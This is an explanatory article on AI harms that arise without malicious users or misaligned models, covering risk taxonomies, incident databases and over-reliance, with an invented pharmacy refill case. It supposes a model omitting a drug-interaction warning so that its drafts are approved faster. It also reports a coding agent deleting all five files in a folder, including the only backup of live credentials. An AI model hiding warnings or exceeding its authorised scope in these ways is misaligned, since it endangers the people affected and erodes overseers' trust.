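# AI harms that involve neither a malicious user nor a misbehaving model

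## What the category includes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes hurt people even though no user intends harm and the model does roughly what its makers built it to do. A clerk approves a wrong recommendation because the last thousand were right. A programmer asks a software assistant to tidy a folder and loses a file that nobody thought to mention. Such harms are called accidents, mistakes or unintentional harm, among other names, and they appear regularly in incident records. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, traces how more than 200 reported incidents unfolded. In some of them, ordinary use of the system caused the harm, without a malfunction or a malicious user.

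### People, models and systems

The developer builds the model or the system. The deployer puts it into use in some setting, and the user gives it tasks or acts on its output. One party can hold several of these roles. In Hoffmann's example, OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and the people who chat with it are its users. If OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot on its GPT-5 model for an insurance company, OpenAI is still the developer, but the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users. Other people are outside the transaction, such as a tenant whose application a landlord's software scores, or a patient whose prescription a pharmacy's software drafts. These people did not choose the system and may not know it exists.

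Legal texts divide the parties differently. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines six main categories of actor, according to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025). These include the "deployer" and the "provider", which is roughly what engineers call a developer.

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model together with its tools, permissions, interface, data and surrounding software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model, which processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as editing files or making purchases, rather than only producing text for a person to read. The distinction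 between model and system matters because a system can do damage while its model performs well. For example, someone may have connected the system to an out-of-date database, or given it permission to delete things it had no need to delete.

CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* counts something as an AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage. Discrimination by a hiring tool that uses applicants' names to recommend candidates meets this test. If a child dials a random number on a phone that has an AI assistant and runs up a large bill, that isn't an AI harm, because the assistant played no part in the call.

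### No intent to harm, no misbehaving model

Two conditions define the category: the user does not intend harm, and the model does not misbehave.

The condition about intent rules out misuse, which is the use of an AI system by someone who intends harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In everyday speech, people can also misuse a system without intending harm. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of an expert meeting on openness in AI, refers to people who "unknowingly misuse" a system and counts the results as unintentional harm. Under the stricter definition, someone who in good faith gives a tool a job it cannot do has not misused it. The category also excludes cases where someone other than the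 user intends the harm. Hoffmann describes apps whose developers designed them to produce sexual images of people without their consent, and attackers who break into systems that other people run.

Misalignment is a model's tendency to act in ways that it can tell its developer or user does not want. It is hard to establish what a model can tell, because its own account of what it knows cannot simply be trusted. Shah and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of reason for a harmful output. An intrinsic reason is present in the model or its training, even if the model cannot put it into words. It is enough that researchers could in principle train a probe (a small detector that reads the network's internal activity) to pick it up. An extrinsic reason is a fact about the world that the model has no access to. In their example, a model tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who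 is at a funeral but has not said so. They class this as a mistake rather than misalignment. Bengio and colleagues note that, depending on context, the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

A system malfunctions when it fails to do what its developer built and presented it to do. If a customer assumes that a drafting tool also checks for errors, but its developer never offered that, the tool has not malfunctioned when it misses an error. A single wrong output is not necessarily a malfunction either. If a developer announces that a translation program gets one sentence in fifty wrong, and it does, the program is working as described, and a lawyer who signs a contract without checking the translation has trusted the program too much.

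Researchers disagree about what counts as misbehaviour, and the boundary of this category depends on the definition. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to what AI companies should tell regulators, limits the term to models that intentionally pursue goals contrary to their developer's intentions, and excludes bugs and capability failures. Yet the guide's "observed misbehavior" category for company reports includes any attempt at an unauthorised action, a deliberately low bar meant to catch early warning signs. The hardest cases to classify are agents like one that deletes the wrong file while tidying up, which would belong in such a report even though it may only have been trying to tidy.

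### A pharmacy refill

In an invented case, a community pharmacy uses an AI assistant to draft refills for a pharmacist to approve. A 71-year-old woman asks for her usual simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The assistant finds the right drug and dose in the pharmacy's record, sees no conflicting drugs listed there, and drafts the refill correctly. But two days earlier she came home from hospital with a prescription for the antibiotic clarithromycin, which nobody has entered in the pharmacy's record. Together the two drugs can cause severe muscle damage. The pharmacist has approved several hundred of the assistant's drafts that month and found no errors. He glances at this one and approves it, and the patient falls ill.

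The missing entry is realistic. Half of the elderly Jordanian patients in *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on discrepancies* had at least one unintentional discrepancy in their medication lists, most often an omission. *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation* also reports that omission is the most common kind of discrepancy, and that up to 40% of discrepancies occur at admission, transfer within the hospital, or discharge. Both concern hospital care, so neither gives the rate at which a neighbourhood pharmacy's records miss a drug, but they show how easily a drug drops off a list when a patient moves between places of care.

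Nobody in the example wanted to hurt the patient, and the model did its job well with the information it had. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case, in which medical staff often pass on key facts by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may lack those facts and make a poor decision. A developer could test the pharmacy's model on ten thousand records and never find the fault, because the fault is not in the model. Shah and colleagues make the general point that one can assess misalignment by examining the model itself, at least for particular inputs, but has to look at the deployment around it to assess misuse and mistakes.

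Whether the assistant contributed to this error depends on what the pharmacist did before he started using it. If he used to ask people at the counter whether anything had changed since their last visit, and stopped because the drafts were so reliable, then the assistant did alter the outcome. But if he never asked, he would likely have made the same error working alone from the same record. In that case the error came mostly from the gap in the record, and the assistant contributed little. Real incidents often leave this question open because nobody wrote down what people did before they had the software.

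The case would be misuse, and so fall outside the category, if the pharmacist knew about the antibiotic, wanted the patient to fall ill, and let the draft through because it gave him cover. This is true even though the assistant's output would be identical.

Or suppose the model can see the antibiotic because the hospital's discharge letter is in the file. It detects the interaction but leaves the warning out of the draft, having learned in training that drafts without warnings get approved faster. This is misalignment because the model hides the warning despite having enough information to tell that the pharmacist would want it.

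The case would be a malfunction if the software misread the 20 milligrams in the record as 80 and the overdose caused the harm. A drafting tool that miscopies a dose fails at the task the pharmacy bought it for. The pharmacist might miss this error for the same reason he missed the antibiotic, in which case the malfunction and a failure of checking would together have caused the harm. Hoffmann warns that such combinations are common in real incidents.

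### Four routes to harm

Some of these harms come from over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong and the person could have known or checked. The pharmacist's draft was wrong for this patient, and one question at the counter would have revealed the error. He had good reason to think the assistant drafted well, because several hundred earlier drafts had been good. But those drafts were poor evidence that the record behind the next one was complete, which was what he needed to know. Bengio and colleagues use the term "automation bias" for the general tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny of their output.

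Harm can also arise when an instruction leaves its limits unstated. Suppose the pharmacy upgrades its assistant to an agent, and the pharmacist tells it to clear the refill queue before lunch. A colleague has set aside a few of the requests to telephone the patients first, but the agent sends those out with the rest. The instruction was harmless, but it did not authorise the agent to override the colleague, and nobody had said so. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that write and manage software. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it, and it can finish its task and still do damage. The paper treats this as a problem of authorisation rather than capability. In one scenario, a user casually asks for a clean-up of a folder containing five files, two of them junk. A cautious agent deletes the two and asks about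 the others. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, deleted all five, including a backup that held the only copy of the credentials for a live system.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) offers a more hopeful view of unstated scope. It points out that training models to follow instructions also makes them better at inferring what the user left out of a request. It concludes that an agent with a harmless objective is increasingly unlikely to find and carry out a plan that overtly harms anyone. The word "overtly" limits this claim a good deal, because it excludes plans that look harmless, such as deleting an old-looking backup that someone later needs.

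In other cases the harm arises from the way the parts interact, even though no single person or component has gone wrong. Suppose the hospital sends its discharge letters as scanned pages, as its contract with local pharmacies requires. The pharmacy's import program reads typed fields and skips images, as specified, and the assistant works from whatever the program delivers. Each part passes its tests, but the assistant never receives the record of the antibiotic. Safety engineers call this a system accident. Checking the parts one by one will not reveal it, so some engineers use systems-theoretic process analysis. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a method that goes beyond the failure of individual components to examine interactions among system parts, human factors and environmental conditions.

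A system that works can also cause harm when it is used in the wrong setting. Suppose the developer designed the assistant for pharmacies whose customers take the same few drugs for years, and it has an excellent record there. A pharmacy chain then installs it in a branch across the road from a hospital, where half of the customers left the hospital that morning with new prescriptions. The software and the quality of its drafts haven't changed, but missing entries are now common. Hoffmann calls this integration harm, which occurs when an otherwise functional system is placed in a context that does not suit it. This harm can occur without any wrong output. If the chain cuts counter staff because the assistant saves time, patients lose the person who used to notice that they looked unwell.

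The routes can overlap. The original refill case already combines misplaced trust with a gap between two record systems, and moving the branch next to the hospital would add a third route, the wrong setting. The routes differ in where someone could have intervened: at the pharmacist's counter, in the wording of the request, in the link between the record systems, or in the chain's choice of branch.

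### Unintended does not mean blameless

Harm that nobody intended can still be someone's fault. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum from consequences that nobody could have foreseen to deliberate harm. In between are cases where developers or deployers negligently failed to consider what their system might do, or recklessly disregarded a danger that was easy to foresee. Outsiders can seldom tell where on this spectrum a case falls, because the evidence is in companies' internal decisions. Hoffmann therefore treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

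The pharmacy case could fall at several points on that spectrum. If the hospital's message was lost that morning in a network fault that nobody had seen before, the harm was close to a pure accident. If pharmacists had complained for a year about missing hospital drugs and the chain's managers never read the complaints, the managers were negligent. If the managers read the complaints but decided against an on-screen reminder because it would slow approvals by ten seconds, they were reckless. All of these versions stay inside the category because nobody wants the patient to be ill.

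Some definitions of an accident exclude harm caused by careless developers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes accidents from misuse and misalignment, and defines an accident as an unintentional failure that causes harm even though the developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. Harm caused by a well-meaning but careless developer fits none of these three headings. Such developers are common, and a definition that requires only the absence of intent would include the harm they cause. Whether their carelessness counts as negligence in law is a separate question, which depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen and done.

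## How risk classifications sort and count these harms

In the late 2010s, people who wrote about AI risk usually classified it as either accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe the usual meanings of these terms in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Misuse happens when people use AI unethically, most clearly when their motives are malicious, as when someone makes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) to disrupt an election. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

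The pharmacy refill fits neither heading well. It was not misuse, because the pharmacist meant his patient no harm, and it was not an accident in this sense, because the assistant did what its developer built it to do. Researchers have since proposed more detailed classifications, and some have used them to count real incidents.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Both headings focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that went wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes the choices and incentives of everyone around it, which they called a structural perspective. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at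 all. According to one prominent account, which historians still debate, this contributed to a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions.

A structural risk arises from the incentives and interactions of many actors, none of whom is solely at fault. One can test for it by imagining that one actor had behaved differently. Taking away a malicious person's access prevents misuse, and a more careful engineer might prevent an accident, but a structural risk stays about the same whichever actor changes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence. If AI helps one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country may fear losing its ability to retaliate and so escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

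Incentives also affect how safely companies build AI systems. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

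So the same crash can be an accident and have structural causes. If structure is a perspective, one can apply it to any harm. It then makes much more sense to ask how much incentives contributed to a particular harm than to ask what share of all AI harm is structural.

The refill case fails the structural test because one question from the pharmacist would have prevented the harm. The structural perspective may still help explain why he did not ask. If every pharmacy chain competes on speed and expects staff to approve a draft in a few seconds, a more careful pharmacist would save this patient but would not much change the number of such errors nationwide.

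### Whether "accident" excuses carelessness

Krueger (2023) criticized the pair of terms more sharply in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or ruins its long-term prospects, but the argument also applies to smaller harms.

Krueger argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. In Krueger's view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, so companies will release systems recklessly unless regulation stops them. Krueger objects to calling the resulting disaster an accident because the word makes it sound unpredictable. That excuses the people who built or released the system, even though they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Krueger also objects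 to calling it misuse, because that implies someone planned the disaster, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and several replied. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety paper, told Krueger that calling a commercial product's failure an "accident" does not excuse the company. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" sounded like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger granted the point, but worried that the word "accident" leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

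Seb Farquhar restated Krueger's claim without disputing it. He understood Krueger to mean that a substantial part of the risk may come from negligent but unintended events, which fall between accident and misuse.

Other readers defended the word "accident". Steven Byrnes pointed out that the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, had the word in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. He wanted a term for any outcome that a system's designers never wanted, however reckless they had been, because newcomers tend to assume that warnings about AI catastrophe are about villains. Rob Bensinger doubted that "recklessness" would work as a replacement, because a researcher who does not feel reckless would conclude that the warning is about somebody else.

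People disagree partly because they understand the word "accident" differently. But Krueger added that he objected mainly to the two-way split, and Byrnes agreed that it is a poor one for existential risk. It also works poorly for the pharmacy. Because it records only intent, it would count both the unforeseen network fault and the managers' year of ignoring complaints as accidents, without separating bad luck from negligence.

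### Outcomes that several parties choose

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, had already raised a different doubt, that the categories of misuse, misalignment and accident seem clear but are hard to apply to a particular story. In Grace's definitions, a bad outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and an accident if nobody in power wanted it but it happened through error.

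In Grace's story, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. The system will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. He suspects that if other businesses keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles even when the people involved expect climate change to be a catastrophe. The systems eventually put all the resources in the universe into keeping many 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

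Bob chose this knowingly, which sounds like misuse, but the AI systems' values prevailed, which sounds like misalignment. It may also have been an accident for the legislators and manufacturers who left the decision to people like Bob. Grace concludes that outcomes result from several parties' interacting choices, so tracing them to one party's values may make no sense.

If misuse requires an intent to harm, Bob's case could still be classed as misalignment, because he does not want the bad outcome and only accepts it to get something he does want. But that label leaves out Bob's part, although the outcome depended on buyers like him. The same difficulty arises without a misaligned AI. The pharmacy managers who rejected an on-screen reminder to save time chose much as Bob did, taking a benefit for themselves and leaving the risk with people who had no say.

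### Google DeepMind's four areas

By 2025 Dafoe, Shah and Farquhar were all at Google DeepMind, and all three were among the authors of its safety paper. That paper, by Shah and colleagues, replaces the pair of accident and misuse with four areas:

- Misuse: the user deliberately instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
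- Mistakes: the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they will have consequences the developer did not intend. For example, an agent running a power grid does not know that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interactions of several people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it.

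The areas group together risks that call for similar countermeasures. Shah and colleagues say the areas are not a categorisation, because they overlap and leave some risks out. None is defined by how careful the developer was, so Krueger's negligent company still has no area of its own. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's summary for general readers, keeps the older term "accidents" where the paper uses "mistakes".

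Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because, with no adversary involved, standard safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce the risk. Such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They leave out structural risks because each may need its own solution, often new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to provide.

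This reasoning depends on the word "severe", which Shah and colleagues use to mean consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They acknowledge that the good record with human mistakes partly reflects how high that bar is. A thousand pharmacies could each injure a patient without the combined harm coming near it. Shah and colleagues do not deny that such harms matter, but they limit the paper to severe ones because it would be too dangerous to wait for those to happen before deciding how to prevent them. People can learn from everyday harms that have already happened, provided that someone has recorded them.

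The refill case comes closest to a mistake, since the assistant did not know about the antibiotic. But the definition concerns only what the AI system did not know, and has no place for the pharmacist, who could have found out. The countermeasures fit imperfectly too. Shah and colleagues list four:

- improving the AI's capabilities
- keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes
- adding "shields" that check whether an action is safe
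- deploying in stages

A more capable model might well have written the same draft from the same record, and a shield that checked that record for drug conflicts would not have blocked the draft. Staged deployment could have helped if someone had compared the first month's drafts with what patients were actually taking.

### Labels for cause and subject

Some schemes give each risk several labels. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks from earlier frameworks. In its causal scheme, coders label each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes the harm), intent (whether the harm is intentional) and timing (whether it arises before or after deployment). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls this perhaps the most prominent scheme of its type. The repository also sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

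The refill harm is unintentional and occurs after deployment, but the entity that caused it is hard to identify. Somebody failed to enter a drug, the assistant drafted the refill, and the pharmacist approved it. A coder who has to choose between human and AI will probably pick whichever one the report presents as the cause. The harm is easier to classify by subject, because one subdomain, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers people who trust or depend on a system inappropriately.

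The repository's designers made these labels for risks described in advance, but people now also use them to classify events that have happened. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to classify incident reports, and MIT's own incident tracker uses both of the repository's schemes. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether categories designed for future risks suit a record of past events.

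The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks under three broad headings: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, the last of which come from the spread of AI through society. Bengio and colleagues put unreliable output and loss of control over AI systems under malfunctions. They discuss automation bias under systemic risks, as a threat to human autonomy. The refill case would have to go there because the software did not malfunction, even though the harm was to one patient.

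### CSET's six mechanisms

Hoffmann built a scheme from incidents rather than theory, first studying more than 200 reports closely for patterns in the chain of events between deployment and harm. That set was not random, so Hoffmann then tested the resulting categories on a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025.

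Three of the six mechanisms are intentional: harm by design (the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose), misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm (a working system in the wrong setting). Hoffmann defines AI failures broadly, to include errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Human oversight fails when the people meant to catch and overrule a system's bad recommendations do not.

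Oversight failure and integration harm come closest to harm with neither a malicious user nor a misbehaving model. The original refill case is an oversight failure, because the pharmacist was supposed to catch what the assistant missed. It would also involve integration harm if the chain had put the assistant in a branch opposite a hospital. Hoffmann allows an incident to have several codes.

The distinction matters in practice because security measures do not address integration harm, and performance tests do not make people better at checking. Hoffmann therefore warns that a policy aimed only at models could neglect both mechanisms.

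Risk classifications are weakest at separating these harms from AI failures. Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI drafted a dangerous prescription. Someone classifying the incident from that report alone may well record a system error, since the draft was wrong for the patient. Only someone who had seen the pharmacy's records would know that the AI had done its job with the information it had. Counts based on press reports may therefore include too many AI failures and too few oversight failures.

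### Two counts

Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 sampled incidents to AI failures, by far the largest group, and found that most incidents arose through unintentional mechanisms. If "most" means more than half (at least 101), at least 12 of them must have involved an oversight failure or integration harm without any AI failure. In another 48, someone intended harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether they had misused an ordinary model or used one that its developer had built to cause harm.

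A much larger count seems to suggest the opposite. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?* and placed 43% of them in the MIT repository's domain for malicious actors and misuse, but only 13% in its domain for failures and limitations of AI systems.

| | Hoffmann | Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Random sample of 200 | 9,001, from January 2016 to September 2026 |
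| Source | AI Incident Database | The same database and two others |
| What coders record | How the harm came about | What type of risk it was |
| Codes per incident | One or more | One main type |
| Largest group | AI failures (89 incidents) | Malicious actors and misuse (43%) |

The results conflict less than they seem to. If 43% of incidents fall in the misuse domain, 57% fall outside it, which is compatible with a finding that most harm is unintentional. It doesn't confirm that finding, because the MIT domains sort by subject and put some deliberate acts, such as attacks on AI systems, under privacy and security. The 13% is not comparable with Hoffmann's 89 incidents, because Hoffmann's AI failures include biased output and false statements by chatbots, which the MIT scheme puts in other domains.

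The classifications also differ in whether they allow overlapping codes. When a system errs and a person fails to catch the error, Hoffmann can record both mechanisms, but Allmendinger and colleagues have to choose one main risk type, so their count leaves out the other contribution. The counts also differ because Hoffmann treats doubtful cases as unintentional.

The sources differ too. More than two thirds of the larger collection, 6,129 incidents, come from a monitor that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs by clustering news reports. The other 2,872 come from the AI Incident Database and a third repository, whose staff select incidents themselves. The larger collection will therefore tend to reflect what the news covers.

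The second half of the same study shows how much selection can matter. It covers only the 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the American financial regulator. In this subset, the share for malicious actors and misuse falls from 43% to 8%, and the share for system failures and limitations rises from 13% to 30%. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents in the misuse domain have no organisation named as the system's provider or deployer. A scammer's deepfake often cannot be traced to a particular tool, whereas the car involved in a crash is usually identified in the report.

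Language models did most of the labelling. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident, and on 100 of them it agreed closely with a human coder (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Opus and a smaller model agreed less on where the harm first arose, with a kappa of 0.73 to 0.80. That label separates errors in a system's own output from problems in how people use it, and the refill case depends on this distinction.

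### Intended purpose and misuse

One label in the larger study comes closer to capturing intent. For each incident, the coders record the system's purpose as the provider describes it. They then record whether the harm arose from use within that purpose or from misuse by the deployer, the user or a third party. The paper gives no totals for this label, but the dataset that Allmendinger and colleagues released includes it.

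The totals would not measure the category directly. "Within purpose" includes harm from a system's errors, bias or design, so it covers malfunctions as well as cases like the refill. "Misuse" here means any use outside the system's purpose, whatever the motive. If the developer sold the pharmacy assistant for customers with stable prescriptions, and the chain put it opposite a hospital in good faith, the coders would have grounds to record misuse by the deployer, while Hoffmann would record integration harm. Because "misuse" covers both malicious misuse and honest misjudgement, researchers who want to know how often harm occurs without bad intent would need to separate the two.

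### What incident databases miss

Definitions partly determine whether the refill case enters a database. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near misses. The OECD requires actual harm, though the harm can come from the use of a system as well as from a malfunction. If the pharmacist had remembered the antibiotic before the patient left, only the AI Incident Database's definition would cover the event. Sidhu and colleagues consider these differences a more serious problem than the variety of classification schemes. Several schemes can describe the same incident in different, useful ways, but definitions determine which events are collected at all and who has legal duties.

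Even with agreed definitions, a harm can be counted only if someone notices it. The patient would need to learn that software had drafted her refill, connect it with her illness and tell someone who would publish the story. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those failures happened inside companies with monitoring tools, and small harms spread across many people outside the company are harder to detect. Other high-risk industries collect reports of near misses, but no widely adopted system does this for AI.

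Journalists then choose which incidents to report. Hoffmann expects the database to overrepresent incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate, and thinks integration harm may be underrepresented compared with misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues add that their sources overrepresent large companies from the English-speaking world. Both biases probably make the category look rarer than it is, since journalists are more likely to report a faked video of a celebrity than a missed line in a medication list.

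Counting by incident hides differences of scale. Allmendinger and colleagues treat one harmful event, or one continuous episode, as one incident. If a pharmacy chain's assistant led to 300 wrong refills over a year, they could therefore count as one incident, the same as a single fraudulent phone call. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to count one model's harm when it is spread across many people or many deployments.

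Some harms never occur as a single event. Hoffmann lists AI's energy use, the effect of over-reliance on AI on education, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships, but excludes them from the study because they rarely appear as individual incidents. A pharmacist who slowly loses the habit of questioning patients would be another example. The loss has no specific date, and a database would show it only if one of the resulting errors became news.

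For these reasons, neither count measures how often AI causes unintentional harm or gives a reliable ratio of unintentional to deliberate harm. Both counts do show that harms without bad intent make up a substantial part of the AI harms that the press reports.

### What companies tell investors

Company disclosures might fill some of the gaps, because companies know things about their systems that journalists do not. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For the 1,901 incidents with suitable filings before and after them, they checked whether the company had named the type of risk involved.

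Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67% of system failures (false information, unreliable performance and security weaknesses) and for 2% of social system harms, such as damage to a society's shared information or the concentration of power. For example, in November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already mentioned harmful content in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not name that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

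The 67% is a generous count because even a very general warning qualified as disclosure. In one match, the researchers accepted Microsoft's statement that AI algorithms may be flawed. The 2% does not isolate harm without bad intent, because 64 of the 169 social system harms concerned disinformation or surveillance, which are often deliberate. The 2% also depends on how finely the risks are sorted. When Allmendinger and colleagues matched by the seven broad domains instead of the 24 subdomains, the undisclosed share of social system harms fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about harm to a society's information.

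Over-reliance falls between the two groups. For more than half of those incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk. Tesla warns investors about its driver-assistance systems, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely don't mention the equivalent risks from their chatbots. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 58% of incidents when they provided the system, but for only 24% when they just deployed it. These filings are therefore likely to be weakest on deployers' decisions, which heavily influence integration harm.

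Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A person who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, whereas damage to a whole society's information rarely gives any individual a claim. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost, so they cannot rule out that some companies bore undisclosed costs. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, which leaves the public record dependent on journalists.

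## Misplaced trust and human checks that fail

Organisations that use AI for serious work often assign a person to catch its errors, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. In the refill case that person was the pharmacist, who let the draft through even though nothing suggests he was lazy or badly trained. Researchers have since put doctors, programmers and ordinary users in similar positions, and many of them also missed errors.

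### Over-reliance and its causes

People over-rely on a system when they accept a wrong output they could have checked. Reasons include automation bias, complacency and loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. The pharmacist would show this bias if the patient mentioned her antibiotic and he followed the screen's recommendation anyway.

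Complacency means no longer watching. A complacent pharmacist has stopped asking the question that would produce contrary evidence, so he has none to disregard.

Loss of skill can stay hidden until the software is wrong or unavailable. Suppose the pharmacist does ask, and hears about the clarithromycin, but after five years of letting software flag interactions he no longer remembers that it is dangerous with simvastatin. The patient still falls ill, even though the pharmacist is paying attention and doesn't trust the software too much.

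Researchers don't all use "complacency" and "bias" this way. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a well-known 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who described complacency as a tendency to rely on automated advice and bias as a tendency to adopt it without independent verification. They explained both by how people divide limited attention. Many medical papers use "automation bias" for any harmful deference to a machine.

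### When trust is reasonable

Someone who redoes all of a system's work gains nothing from having it, so trust as such can't be the fault. A check is worth making when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the check reveals an error, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a question at the counter takes 30 seconds and turns up a dangerous missing drug once in 2,000 customers. The pharmacy then spends almost 17 hours of questions for each one it finds. That may be worthwhile to prevent severe muscle damage, but hardly to prevent a mild rash. In the branch opposite the hospital, where the question might turn up a missing drug once in 50 customers, the price falls to 25 minutes. The same trust in the same software can be sensible in one branch and careless in the other.

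The value of p depends on the check as well as on the system. Even if the pharmacist rereads the record carefully, his chance of finding a drug that nobody entered is close to zero.

People can also trust AI too little. A doctor who ignores an AI system's good advice can harm patients, as can one who follows its bad advice, so a fair test of reliance has to count both errors.

### Why a better system may not reduce harm much

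The number of errors that reach the world is

harms = cases × error rate × share missed

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. If its human reviewers miss 40% of the 50 errors, 20 people are harmed. The developer then improves the system, and the error rate falls to 2%. If the reviewers stay as alert as before, 8 people are harmed. But if they have come to expect correct answers and now miss 90% of the 20 errors, 18 people are harmed, so cutting the error rate by 60% has reduced the harm by only 10%.

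A smaller improvement could make things worse. If the error rate is 3% and reviewers miss 90% of the errors, 27 people are harmed, more than under the original system. A system with a 3% error rate harms as many people as the original when reviewers miss two thirds of its errors.

The 90% figure is invented, but researchers have long described people relaxing in this way. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on automation which found that the better a system performs, the less prepared people are when they eventually have to take over. The paper's collection of 695 incidents includes cases where supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected.

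The formula can also be used to argue for dropping the reviewer. At an error rate of 2%, harms cannot exceed 20 even if nobody checks anything, so a good enough system without supervision is no worse than a mediocre one with it. The formula leaves out some things that affect whether this argument works. Reviewers sometimes overrule correct outputs, which adds errors, and the few errors a good system still makes may be the most plausible or the most serious.

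### Experiments with physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

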